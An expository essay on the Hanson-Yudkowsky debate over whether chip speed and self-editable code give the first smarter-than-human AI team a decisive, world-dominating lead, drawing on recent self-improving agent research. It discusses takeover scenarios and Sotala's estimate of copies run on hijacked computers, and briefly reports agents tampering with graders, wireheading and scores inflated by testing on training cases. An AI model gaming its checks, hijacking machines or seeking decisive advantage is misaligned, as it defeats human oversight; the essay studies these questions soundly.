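# Are the Advantages of Silicon and Self-Modifiable Code Shared by All AI Teams, or Do They Go to the First Team with Smarter-than-Human AI?

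## Where the question comes from

An artificial intelligence (AI) as capable as a person would have some advantages over a human brain because it is software. It would run on silicon chips, which switch far faster than nerve cells fire, and it could read and rewrite its own code, which no one can do with a brain. Writers on the future of AI have long argued about how fast such a machine could improve itself, and about whether the gains would go to everyone who builds AI or mainly to the first team to build one that is smarter than people.

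Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave one answer in a parenthesis in *Debating Yudkowsky*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 3 July 2011. He wrote that silicon and self-modifiable code, whatever advantage they give a machine over a brain, are not among the insights that could put one AI team far ahead, since "they are available to all competing AI teams". Self-modifiable code is software that the AI running on it can inspect, change, test and, if a change goes wrong, restore. Hanson gave no argument for the claim and seems to have thought it needed none.

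The parenthesis follows a story about how a single team might win. Suppose the team discovers a powerful insight into how thinking works in general, which people cannot use themselves because it requires a differently built brain. The team builds an AI around it. That AI then finds more such insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, even if those teams share their results. It rebuilds itself around each new one, and after a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world combined.

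Hanson notes that rival teams also have fast chips and editable code, so one team can pull ahead only with something the others lack. This answers a possible objection that a team hardly needs insights of that size because any AI would already have those advantages.

### The debates of 2008 and 2011

Hanson was writing four days after a live debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two had once shared the blog, where they argued the matter at length between June and December 2008. The institute later collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In that exchange, "foom" is slang for a local intelligence explosion, in which rapid self-improvement inside one project lets it outgrow the rest of the world.

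In November 2008, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Neither man's case depended on certainty, and Hanson said in 2011 that he was glad somebody was working on the possibility.

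Hanson had opened the November exchange with a non-AI example, an imagined company called UberTool that makes tools for making tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each better tool to design the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, however far-sighted the first few may be.

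Yudkowsky thought the crucial difference between an AI and Engelbart's team was that an AI could improve the algorithms it thinks with. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still smarter one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky called the process recursive self-improvement and illustrated it with memory. If an AI writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses itself, it can install the new algorithm and start its next problem with a better memory. A neuroscientist who worked out a better way for brains to store memories would still have to rely on their existing memory.

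Hanson's first reconstruction of the argument, in *AI Go Foom*, starts from the premise that a machine can rewrite all of its code, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. Machines therefore have an advantage at improving themselves, and the argument concludes that one computer could go within days from less than human intelligence to a position from which it could take over the world. Yudkowsky answered with his own formulation, about what happens when a process of improvement is fed its own output, so the reconstruction is not quite his. But it shows what was at stake in the later parenthesis. The premise is about a machine's advantage over a human being, while the conclusion is about one machine's advantage over everyone, including everyone else's machines.

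### Fast growth and local growth

Yudkowsky said in December 2008 that most critics of his scenario objected to the word "fast", but Hanson objected to "local". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, though ten days later he added that his argument would still hold if the intelligence explosion took two years.

Suppose every software company can rent the same AI programmers, and output everywhere begins to double each month. This growth is worldwide, and no company gets ahead, because its rivals are improving at the same pace with the same tools. Now suppose one company's AI doubles in ability each month while everyone else's does not improve. Growth is just as fast but local, and the rest of the industry soon hardly matters.

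Hanson mostly accepted the first picture. He thought past trends gave reason to watch for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to a world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. He imagined a large community of AI developers who follow common standards, share much of what they build, and sell to real customers. He wrote that the AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to picture a single project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

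Yudkowsky and Hanson debated live on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers and the first industrialists did of theirs, and Hanson opposed it.

The motion uses farming and industry to gauge how much a first mover usually keeps. On Hanson's account, farming spread roughly half through the first farmers taking over territory and half through their neighbours copying them and intermarrying with them. Industry gave Edinburgh some advantage and northern Europe a larger one, but the early industrial regions needed a large economy around them, and others could imitate them. The motion leaves out the older case of early humans, who took nearly everything. Hanson said they displaced their rivals because other species had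 little way to copy them, trade with them or share their technology. He also observed that the gains had spread more equally with each of these three transitions, mainly because information leaked more easily. Economists call such leakage a spillover, meaning that one party's progress reaches others through publication, sale, hiring, imitation or theft.

Yudkowsky thought the human case was the better guide. One species had beaten all the others, he said, and he expected one project to cross the threshold of intelligence in much the same way. Three transitions are a small sample for either man. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the statistician Olle Häggström similarly argued that Hanson's series of growth spurts was too short to predict the next one. Häggström, who leaned somewhat towards Yudkowsky, traced much of the disagreement to method. Hanson extends past patterns, while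 Yudkowsky analyzes a mechanism and deduces what it would do in conditions no one has yet seen. Their treatment of silicon and editable code fits this description fairly well, since Yudkowsky asks what a mind could do with them and Hanson asks how long first movers have kept such advantages to themselves in the past.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both considered the same scenario, which Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had borrowed. In it, a small team of programmers working in a basement adds a few deep insights of its own to what others have published and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo inventing the submarine, undersea cities and nuclear weapons on a private island. He thought this made good fiction but was not how innovation works.

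Before the debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, with most of the movement towards having no opinion. Hanson reported the result on Overcoming Bias but put little weight on his win, since contrarians usually win such debates.

### Architecture and content

Hanson thought the dispute came down to what makes a mind powerful. In December 2008 he divided a mind's features into content and architecture. Content is the small, modular features, the many things a mind has learned or been given. Architecture is the most important and least modular features. Knowing how to fill in a particular tax form is content, because a mind can gain or lose that skill and stay otherwise much the same. The way a mind learns any skill is architecture, and changing it would affect nearly everything the mind does.

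Hanson liked to compare minds to New York City. He thought most of a mind's power lay in its routines, strategies and facts, much as New York's value lies in the many specific things its many people do. Someone could easily list the city's design failings, such as misplaced roads and subway lines, and lay out a better-planned city on empty desert, but Hanson predicted that few people would move there. A better street plan would not replace all that activity. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. He pointed out that chimpanzees, whose brains have nearly the same parts as ours, do not compete with us in any branch of science.

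The line between content and architecture shifted during the debate. When Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on how much better than a human head a mind could be, Hanson granted that a head could hold far more than it does. He said he would call most of the additions content, though Yudkowsky might call them architecture, and that a million little pieces of architecture would amount to content anyway. In a race between teams, the size of the pieces matters more than the label. One team will have trouble keeping a million small improvements to itself, because they are likely to turn up in many places, but it could be the only one with a single decisive insight. The rest of the debate was mainly about whether any such insights remain to be found.

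Silicon and editable code fit awkwardly into this scheme. They are about as basic as a feature can be, and no one can add them to a brain piece by piece, so by Hanson's definition they look like architecture. In the note, he set them aside because every team would have them, not because of how deep or useful they are.

### Whether the potential exists, and who gets it

The idea behind the note had already come up in the live debate. Yudkowsky held up a laptop and said it ran at about two billion cycles a second, compared with about two hundred for a brain. If an architecture let the laptop do what a brain does a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Hanson answered, "Lots of people have those machines in their basements." To win, a team would need something better than the machines all the others had.

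Yudkowsky replied that they were now discussing two topics at once, which he soon separated into the questions "Does that potential exist?" and "Is that potential centralized?" The first is whether the best mind that anyone could build would be able to take over if it were placed in today's world. The answer to the second depends on who builds it, in what order, and whether the builders trade insights or hide them from one another, as financial firms do.

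Hanson conceded almost everything on the first question. An audience member asked whether someone could travel a thousand years into the future, bring back an object the size of the room, and use it to take over the present world. Hanson had no doubt that they could. Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked about an object of that size, and Hanson said, "Probably." But Hanson doubted that "intelligence" names one thing that a designer can simply increase, and he thought such power would come from slow accumulation.

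Hanson did not change his position on the second question. Near the end, another member of the audience asked about whole-brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. If an emulated brain could run twenty times faster than a living one, why would that not give one project an explosive lead? Hanson answered that if everyone's emulations run twenty times faster, and no team's are more cost-effective than another's by anything like that factor, the economy becomes richer and grows faster, but no group has a local advantage. He did allow an exception, though he thought it relatively unlikely. If computing happened to be cheap when the last piece of emulation technology was ready, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once.

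Yudkowsky complained, with some justification, that Hanson kept switching between claiming that no large gap exists above human ability and claiming that the world will cross it together. When Yudkowsky raised the possibility of generating knowledge a million times faster, Hanson answered that decades of computers had not greatly changed the economy's growth rate, which is relevant to whether a speedup is possible but not to who would get it.

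But Yudkowsky's own argument shifts the other way, from an AI's advantage over people to one team's advantage over others. He listed things an AI could do that a person cannot: run on a two-gigahertz chip, read and write every part of itself, and test which of its mental processes work best. In his closing statement he said that the first AI that really works would have "a pretty large advantage relative to the biological system", and concluded that the thing to watch for was somebody building a prototype. That advantage would put the prototype's owners ahead of other teams only if those teams were still doing their research with biological brains, which Yudkowsky expected.

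The two men nearly always discussed chip speed and editable code in comparison with a brain. A team's lead is measured against other teams, either in months or as a ratio of capability. If every competing team can obtain a benefit at about the same time and cost, it is a shared advantage and gives no team a lead, however large an advantage it is over brains. In his note, Hanson treats silicon and self-modifiable code as shared advantages without examining each one or asking whether all teams could put them to use equally soon. The question is therefore which advantages over brains are also advantages over rival teams.

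## What silicon and editable code give a digital mind

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at Yudkowsky's institute, listed what a mind gains by running on a computer. Sotala compared digital minds with human beings, as the debate did, and covered both AI built from scratch and "uploads" (emulated human brains).

The advantages of a digital mind that could matter in a race between AI teams are its serial speed and its ability to copy itself, use extra hardware, store exact memories and back them up, inspect its own workings, edit and test its own design, and merge what its separate copies learn. These advantages differ considerably in size and in how much a team must already have before it benefits from them.

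### Serial speed

Serial speed is the rate at which a mind completes steps that must happen one after another. A mind with twice the serial speed of a human brain does two seconds' worth of human thinking every second. Sotala notes that small differences add up, since a mind that is 10% faster gains more than a month every year. Hiring more staff lets an organisation do more work in parallel, but it doesn't make anyone think faster.

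The difference is far larger in Yudkowsky's laptop example. The ratio of two billion cycles a second to two hundred is ten million, though he assumed a speedup of only one million. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at that speedup a year of thinking takes a little over 31 seconds, as he said. He then put all the time since Socrates at about eight hours, but Socrates died some 2,400 years before the debate, and 2,400 years of thinking would take about 21 hours. The full ratio of ten million doesn't give eight hours either, since the same thinking would then take about two hours.

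The slip doesn't harm his argument, but clock rate is a poor guide to thinking speed. In one clock cycle a chip carries out a few small operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Neurons are slow, but tens of billions of them work at the same time. A fair comparison would count all the operations needed to do what a brain does, and nobody knows that number. Among the estimates Sotala collected, Hans Moravec put it at 100 billion operations a second and Nick Bostrom at 100 trillion, both for an AI free to use any method that works. An emulation that copied the brain in detail would need at least a billion billion operations a second.

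Suppose the laptop managed fifty operations in each cycle, or 100 billion a second. On Moravec's figure it would think at human speed, and on Bostrom's at a thousandth of that. An emulation would run at a ten-millionth of human speed or less, which cancels the whole advantage in clock rate. Yudkowsky had said his speedup depended on a suitable architecture, and he granted that computers had so far run "spreadsheet algorithms" rather than the brain's.

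Adding chips speeds up a job only to the extent that the work can be split among them. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* processors, the job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. When 95% of the work can be split, a thousand processors make the job about 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. Language models are also limited in this way because they write a piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before. Extra chips can therefore easily run many conversations at once, but speeding up a single conversation is much harder.

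The same formula applies to a fast mind that has to wait for physical processes. If a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, even a mind a million times faster than a person will finish it only about ten times sooner. Such waiting would also limit what Sotala calls a speed explosion, in which digital researchers design faster chips, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. If each doubling of speed took only two years of the researchers' own time, the doublings would take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and an endless series of them would fit into four years. But if building the chips added a year each time, every doubling would take more than a year.

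Fast minds would also outpace their colleagues. The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* imagines a researcher working alone in a room where extra time passes. Research depends on explaining and defending one's work to other people, and without them the researcher can easily spend a year on a mistaken approach or on reinventing something standard in another field. A group in the room would do better, but it could still fall into groupthink or lack the expertise it needed. Nobody can quantify this limit, but it is familiar from ordinary academic life.

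### Copying and adding hardware

A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing skilled work, and by Sotala's figures, raising an American child to 18 cost over $200,000. Copying a digital mind takes about as long as copying any other large file, and the copy starts with everything the original knew. The main cost of a copy is the hardware to run it on.

The computing power each copy needs limits how many an AI can run. Sotala estimated how many copies an AI could run on hijacked computers if it were no better at hijacking them than the best criminals of the day. With 350,000 machines, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, and a mind that needs 10 trillion operations a second, it could run about 12,000 copies. This result depends heavily on how much computation a mind needs. On Bostrom's estimate, the same machines would run 1,200 copies, and they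 could not run even one detailed brain emulation at full speed.

Copies also share the same blind spots. Ten thousand copies of a programmer who knows no chemistry can write a great deal of code, but none of them can supply the missing chemistry. Copies would be most useful on work that divides into many separate pieces, such as trying a long list of possible experiments.

Unlike a brain, a digital mind can also move to larger hardware. Amdahl's law limits how much extra processors would speed up a fixed task, but they could let the mind take on a larger task or consider more possibilities at once. Sotala suggests that this might work like a bigger working memory and make the mind more intelligent in general, because brain size correlates with intelligence both within and between species. That correlation is weak evidence about machines, though. A stronger point, which Hanson conceded for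 emulations, is that hardware may be plentiful by the time the software is ready. The benefit would vary between teams because they don't all have the same number of chips.

### Memory, backup and inspection

Computers can save and restore information exactly. Sotala gives the example of an emulated worker who is saved while rested and keen, then restored from that snapshot whenever fatigue sets in. For a mind that edits itself, the greater benefit is being able to undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version, which a surgeon who damages a brain cannot do.

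Exact storage does not give an AI perfect recall, though. A current AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and keeps its records. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long tasks the scaffold shortens or drops older material from what the model reads, even though the full record is still on disk. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists as a common fault a summary that leaves out an instruction the agent still needs.

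A digital mind could in principle read every instruction and number it is made of. According to Sotala, it would gain from this only if it understood its own architecture well enough to know which changes made sense. An AI whose builders had made it easy to understand might read its own design documents, while an emulated brain would be little better placed to understand itself than a neuroscientist studying a brain. How much a digital mind could gain also depends on whether intelligence has a compact theory or is a collection of special tricks. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a similar question in terms of content and architecture.

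Current agents already benefit a good deal from reading records of their own behaviour. Shah and Kathrotia report that an AI trying to improve a scaffold makes little progress beyond the starting level if it sees only test scores or short summaries. With full records of past runs and earlier versions of the code, it can identify recurring faults and tell whether they come from the scaffold or from a limit of the model. For example, the scaffold needs repair if the model's written reasoning contains the right correction but the editing tool rejects the format. Changing the scaffold is unlikely to help when every tool works and the model still gets the subject wrong on each attempt.

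### What a present system can change in itself

In 2011 "self-modifiable code" suggested a program that could rewrite all of itself. A language model does not fit that description well, because most of its ability lies in its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, rather than in code that someone wrote.

The scaffold is the easiest part to change because it is ordinary software. An agent can rewrite its instructions, its tools or the way it checks its work, and test the result the same day. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, but less stable.

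An AI can also edit the code that trains a model. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, built a system called autoresearch in which an agent does this by running experiments on a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that twenty of the resulting changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, left the system running overnight on company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. In both cases the agent was improving another model's training rather than its own. This would be self-modification only if the improved process produced the agent's successor.

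Further training changes the weights themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and choose training settings, and rewarded it when its proposals improved the updated model's performance. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the start-up Hexo Labs in which an AI edits an agent's scaffold until progress stalls and then trains the agent's weights. In one test, the agent matched descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Editing the scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training the weights then raised it to 70.1%.

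Neither AI in that experiment was modifying itself, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the editing and the agent it improved ran on a different model. The last 20 points are also probably inflated, because during training the agent earned its rewards by running its programs on the same test cases that produced the final score.

Redesigning the weights directly would mean working out which numbers to change and writing in new ones, as a programmer corrects a line of code. None of these systems does that. Ren and colleagues trace research on neural networks that learn to alter their own weights back to the early 1990s, but those networks do so by a learned rule, not according to a design. So present systems can inspect, change, test and restore their scaffolds. They can also copy, retrain, test and restore weights, but they understand very little of what the weights contain.

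### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. The title refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical software, so the new system relies on tests.

The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a version from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That version studies the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then attempts ten programming tasks, and fifty more if it passes. The system discards any version that has lost the ability to edit code.

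After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. It had given itself more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The underlying language model never changed. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly six new versions a day, which is far slower than a year of thought in half a minute.

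Two comparison runs help separate the causes. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so improvements in the agents never improved the editing, and the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. In the full run, the line that led to the best agent twice got worse before it got better. The archive let the system keep those weaker versions without depending on them alone, which is perhaps the clearest evidence that backup is worth having.

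Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, improved the method by giving each agent more evidence. An agent compares its failures on different tasks, and compares its attempt at a task with one by an agent from another line of descent. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% in about 40 hours on eight high-end chips. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it rose less, from 68.3% (41 tasks solved) to 78.3% (47 solved). An earlier method solved 44 of those tasks, only three fewer.

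Some of the largest gains came in good part from starting with a very basic agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, and fell short of the best commercial ones. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that builds its own tools while it works. It solved 45.8% of 731 harder problems, a modest improvement on the 43.6% solved by a well-known hand-built agent with the same language model.

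These agents could change how they worked but not the whole procedure by which they improved themselves. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit most of that procedure too. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. On predicting which research papers a conference would accept, their median test score rose from 0 to 71%, while a version whose editor could not change stayed at 0. The first agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise came from correcting the format. Stronger evidence of self-improvement is that editing procedures developed on paper review and robotics then produced better graders of olympiad mathematics, a subject not used in developing them. The paper does not claim to show improvement that speeds itself up.

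The gains from such editing depend partly on how much better the algorithms could be. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. However, people found those algorithms, and algorithms for few other problems have improved as much.

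Editing can also go wrong in ways that tests miss. Shah and Kathrotia warn that agents rewriting their whole scaffold tend to fit the test tasks too closely or break one part while fixing another. An agent may also raise its score by tampering with the grading program, so they advise keeping that program where the agent cannot alter it. Sotala described a similar danger, called wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it only seems to be reaching its goals.

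### Merging what copies learn

If copies of a mind could pool their experience, each could learn something different and all of them would end up knowing what any one had learned. Sotala thought this would work to the extent that skills come in separable modules that one mind can hand to another. Notes, tools and code are easy to share, but anything learned through changes across the whole mind is harder to share because no single part contains it.

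The Mendel Gödel Machine gives some idea of how much pooling helps. When one agent fails a task that another has solved, the system shows it a record of the successful attempt. The agent then works out what to adopt and writes its own version, instead of having the other agent's code pasted in. The system scored 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks with this step and 74.6% without it. The gain is large for such a simple exchange, but it comes from one small set of tasks, and each agent still had to understand what the other had done.

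### What each advantage requires

The table sorts the advantages by the least a team must have before it can use them.

| Advantage | Least it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hardware | Only chips | Steps that must happen in sequence |
| Exact storage and backup | Only chips | A full record is not a usable memory |
| Thinking faster than people | A working digital mind | Experiments and factories keep their own pace |
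| Copying | A working digital mind | Hardware to run the copies; shared blind spots |
| Inspecting its own code and records | A working digital mind | Weights are easy to read but hard to understand |
| Editing and testing its scaffold | A working digital mind that can program | The quality of the tests; an unchanged model |
| Merging what copies learn | A working digital mind for notes and code; a mind able to do AI research for deeper changes | Many skills are not separable |
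| Redesigning its training or its weights | A mind able to do AI research | Computing cost; poor understanding of weights |

Programming and research overlap. Writing a better file editor takes a competent programmer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could do it in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Working out why an agent keeps failing is closer to research. Liu and colleagues warn that their comparisons help only if the underlying model can diagnose the causes of failure, and that a model better at coding but weaker at general reasoning might improve itself less.

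## Available to every team, usable by which?

Any AI team can buy chips and write software that a machine could in principle edit. But several of the advantages are useless to a team whose AI cannot yet program or do research. Hanson's note does not distinguish between having an advantage and being able to use it, and most of the disagreement about the note stems from that distinction.

### Hanson's argument

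In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every AI team builds on silicon chips and editable code.
2. Something that all the teams have cannot explain why one of them pulls ahead.
3. So if one team does pull ahead, the explanation must be something that the others lack.

Hanson reasoned the same way about both hardware and editable code in the live debate. He answered Yudkowsky's laptop example by saying that lots of people had such machines in their basements, then added, "You have to imagine that your basement has something better." When an audience member asked whether self-improving software might persuade him of Yudkowsky's position, he replied that such software already existed but "just does a lousy job of it". If it got steadily better at improving itself, no single team would gain much. To get a large advantage, a team would need a clever insight that made its software vastly better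 at self-improvement than anyone else's.

In a 2013 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he granted that an AI's ability to change its own design would be a new factor in the world and could make a difference. But he wrote that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had sped up greatly and lastingly only three times, so one more factor seemed unlikely to produce a foom.

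The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is true but incomplete. An advantage that every team shares doesn't explain why one of them wins, but it can affect how much a difference between them matters. Suppose ten cooks own the same Japanese cookbook, and one of them learns to read Japanese. Her dinners improve because she learned the language, but how much they improve depends on the book. A better book would put her further ahead of the other nine, even though they own it too.

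Hanson's three steps establish that there must be some further difference, but not how large it has to be. He had in mind a powerful insight into the architecture of thinking, and he gave reasons for believing such insights are rare. But the difference could also be a head start of a few weeks with a machine just good enough to use what everyone already has.

### The reply

Yudkowsky never set out his answer in steps, but his remarks in 2011 suggest the following one.

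1. Speed, copying and self-editing do nothing for AI research until an AI can do research.
2. Until then, every team relies on human researchers, whose brains no one can edit.
3. Different teams will reach that point at different times.
4. So the first team to reach it has, for a while, the sole use of advantages that were open to everyone.

He told the audience that the first project to cross the threshold of intelligence would have a working mind that it could improve in many ways. All other thinking on the planet would happen in human brains, which are not "end-user-modifiable" and could not make very good use of insights into how to think better.

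A reader of Overcoming Bias put this in numbers in a comment under Hanson's post. Let H be the number of insights the best human AI researcher produces each week. The reader would not be surprised if the first AI to surpass that person produced 10H or 100H, and thought this could be a very significant advantage for whoever had the AI. The comment is a good answer to Hanson because it holds even if every insight is small and the AI only finds them faster.

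At 100H, the AI would do in a week what the best human researcher does in nearly two years. But a rival with 1,000 researchers, each a tenth as productive as the best, would match that output if they never duplicated one another's work. An AI at 10H would add only a tenth as much as that staff produces.

To get far ahead, the team would have to copy its AI researcher many times. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer already has enough compute for the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ. The estimate assumes AI that is as good at research as a human expert and costs about as much to run as today's systems. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the gain would come from the number of copies, and copying is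 one of the advantages Hanson counted as available to everyone.

The reader also assumed that the first AI to beat the best human would beat that person by a wide margin. An AI that reached 1.1H, and then 1.2H a month later, would also be the first superior researcher, but its owners would gain little from being first.

### A threshold or a slope

In the live debate, Hanson asked whether there would be a sudden threshold at which "entire heads go into the laptops all at once", or whether laptops would slowly acquire the abilities that heads contain. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change. He said that getting 90% of a human being right does not produce 90% of a scientist, just as dialling 90% of his telephone number correctly does not reach 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

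An AI's effects can change abruptly even if its ability grows gradually. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one other atom to split, and grows if the average is above one. Builders who add uranium a little at a time still cross that threshold at a definite moment.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar threshold for AI research. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. They use a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, to say which effect is stronger once AI does all the research. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. AI had gradually become useful in research, but in September 2026 they judged that the productivity gains from automating research were still too small to set off an intelligence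 explosion, though probably approaching the necessary level.

A threshold of this kind does not by itself favour one team. If all the teams cross it within a few days of one another and share their results, the whole field speeds up. Hanson found such fast but worldwide growth plausible.

On the other hand, one team could gain a large advantage even if AI ability improves smoothly. Suppose that AI does its share of a research project almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. By Amdahl's law, the project runs twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work and 2.04 times as fast when it does 51%. At 98% it runs fifty times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A lead of one percentage point would hardly matter for years, and then would make the leader twice as fast as the other team. In practice the effect would be weaker, because experiments take time whoever runs them. Still,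 Yudkowsky's side doesn't need a sudden jump in ability, provided ability improves fast enough for a short delay to matter.

Hanson agreed with a similar point. An audience member asked whether a local explosion would be more likely if AI went from a tenth of human effectiveness to ten times it in less time. Hanson said it would, if every other speed stayed the same, but added that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. If every team receives the others' small improvements each day, they can all make the same rapid progress together.

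The first two steps of the reply are also too simple. Extra hardware and exact storage help a team before it has AI that can do research, and an AI that can only program can already improve its scaffold. The teams behind the leader would also have AI to help them, rather than relying on unaided brains. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. A team slightly behind the leader would therefore have slightly worse AI, and if one of the leader's insights leaked, that team could build it into its own AI. Yudkowsky's contrast fits a race in which only one team has working AI.

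### How long the first team is alone

The private period ends when a rival builds a comparable AI, learns how the leader built its own, or gains access to the leader's. Yudkowsky expected the leader to keep its secrets. When asked whether the team in the basement would release nothing until its AI could take over the world, he answered that they were "not planning to have any windows in the basement".

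Hanson thought secrets would leak anyway. He pointed out that a software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them, because it also gains from other companies' leaks. Yudkowsky replied that an organisation can keep secrets if it spends enough to do so, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example.

The two sides disagreed less about secrecy than they seemed to. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate, wrote at the time that organisations quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. Hanson answered that he had never denied that people keep secrets, only claimed that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, and it is compatible with a project keeping its advances secret for several months.

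How much a team can do in several months depends on how fast its AI works. Three private months with an AI researcher that thinks at human speed provide three months of thinking. If it thinks twenty times faster, as in the emulation example from the live debate, they provide five years of thinking, although faster thinking would not speed up the experiments themselves. At Yudkowsky's speedup of a million, they would provide 250,000 years.

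The period can also start before anyone outside the team knows about it. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the relevant AI systems internally, and that much research could be automated without outsiders noticing. A rival that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to change its plans. The leader may not know whether it is alone, either. Two teams could each have a capable AI in secret, in which case neither would have sole use of these advantages.

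### Can rivals buy the mind?

Hanson gave another answer in a post on 9 December 2008, *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or human beings. Economists could model AIs better by letting them copy themselves, save backups, run at various speeds, and buy or sell parts of their minds.

Yudkowsky objected that this left out the main thing. An AI could expand its brain onto more hardware and redesign its own software, and he thought the gains from this would be much steeper than the gains from being faster, let alone more numerous. Hanson replied that both seemed "included in the mind parts that can be bought or sold". In his view, their debate had been about how easily anyone could improve the parts and how much a mind would gain from better ones.

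If the leader sells, the private period may be very short, because a team with a poor planning system could buy a good one that it could not build. But Shulman had argued two weeks earlier, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, that the leader might prefer to wait. In his scenario, a project can emulate its own engineers for less than it would cost to hire people. If it sells the technology, it soon loses sole control of it, because intellectual property is hard to protect. If it first improves the emulations in private, it can make them far more valuable. Yudkowsky added that the leader would get its emulated researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would compound.

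Hanson thought they were making an elementary mistake in economics. The true cost to a team of using its own AI is the opportunity cost, the price others would have paid to use it. Suppose an AI researcher costs $10 an hour to run and rivals would pay $200 an hour to rent it. A team that keeps the AI for its own research gives up $190 in profit every hour, so the AI costs the team $200 an hour, the same as it would cost a rival. Hanson added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves at cost, they would join large cooperatives and buy everything from one another. He said that most conglomerates are in fact more efficient when broken up.

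This argument is good for firms that want income but weaker for teams in a race, because each hour of research the leader rents out also helps a rival catch up. If keeping that part of its lead is worth more than $190 to the leader, it will refuse the $200. Hanson saw this and objected that Shulman was assuming groups would build up wealth because they expected a war. So they disagreed about trade partly because they disagreed about what the leading team would want.

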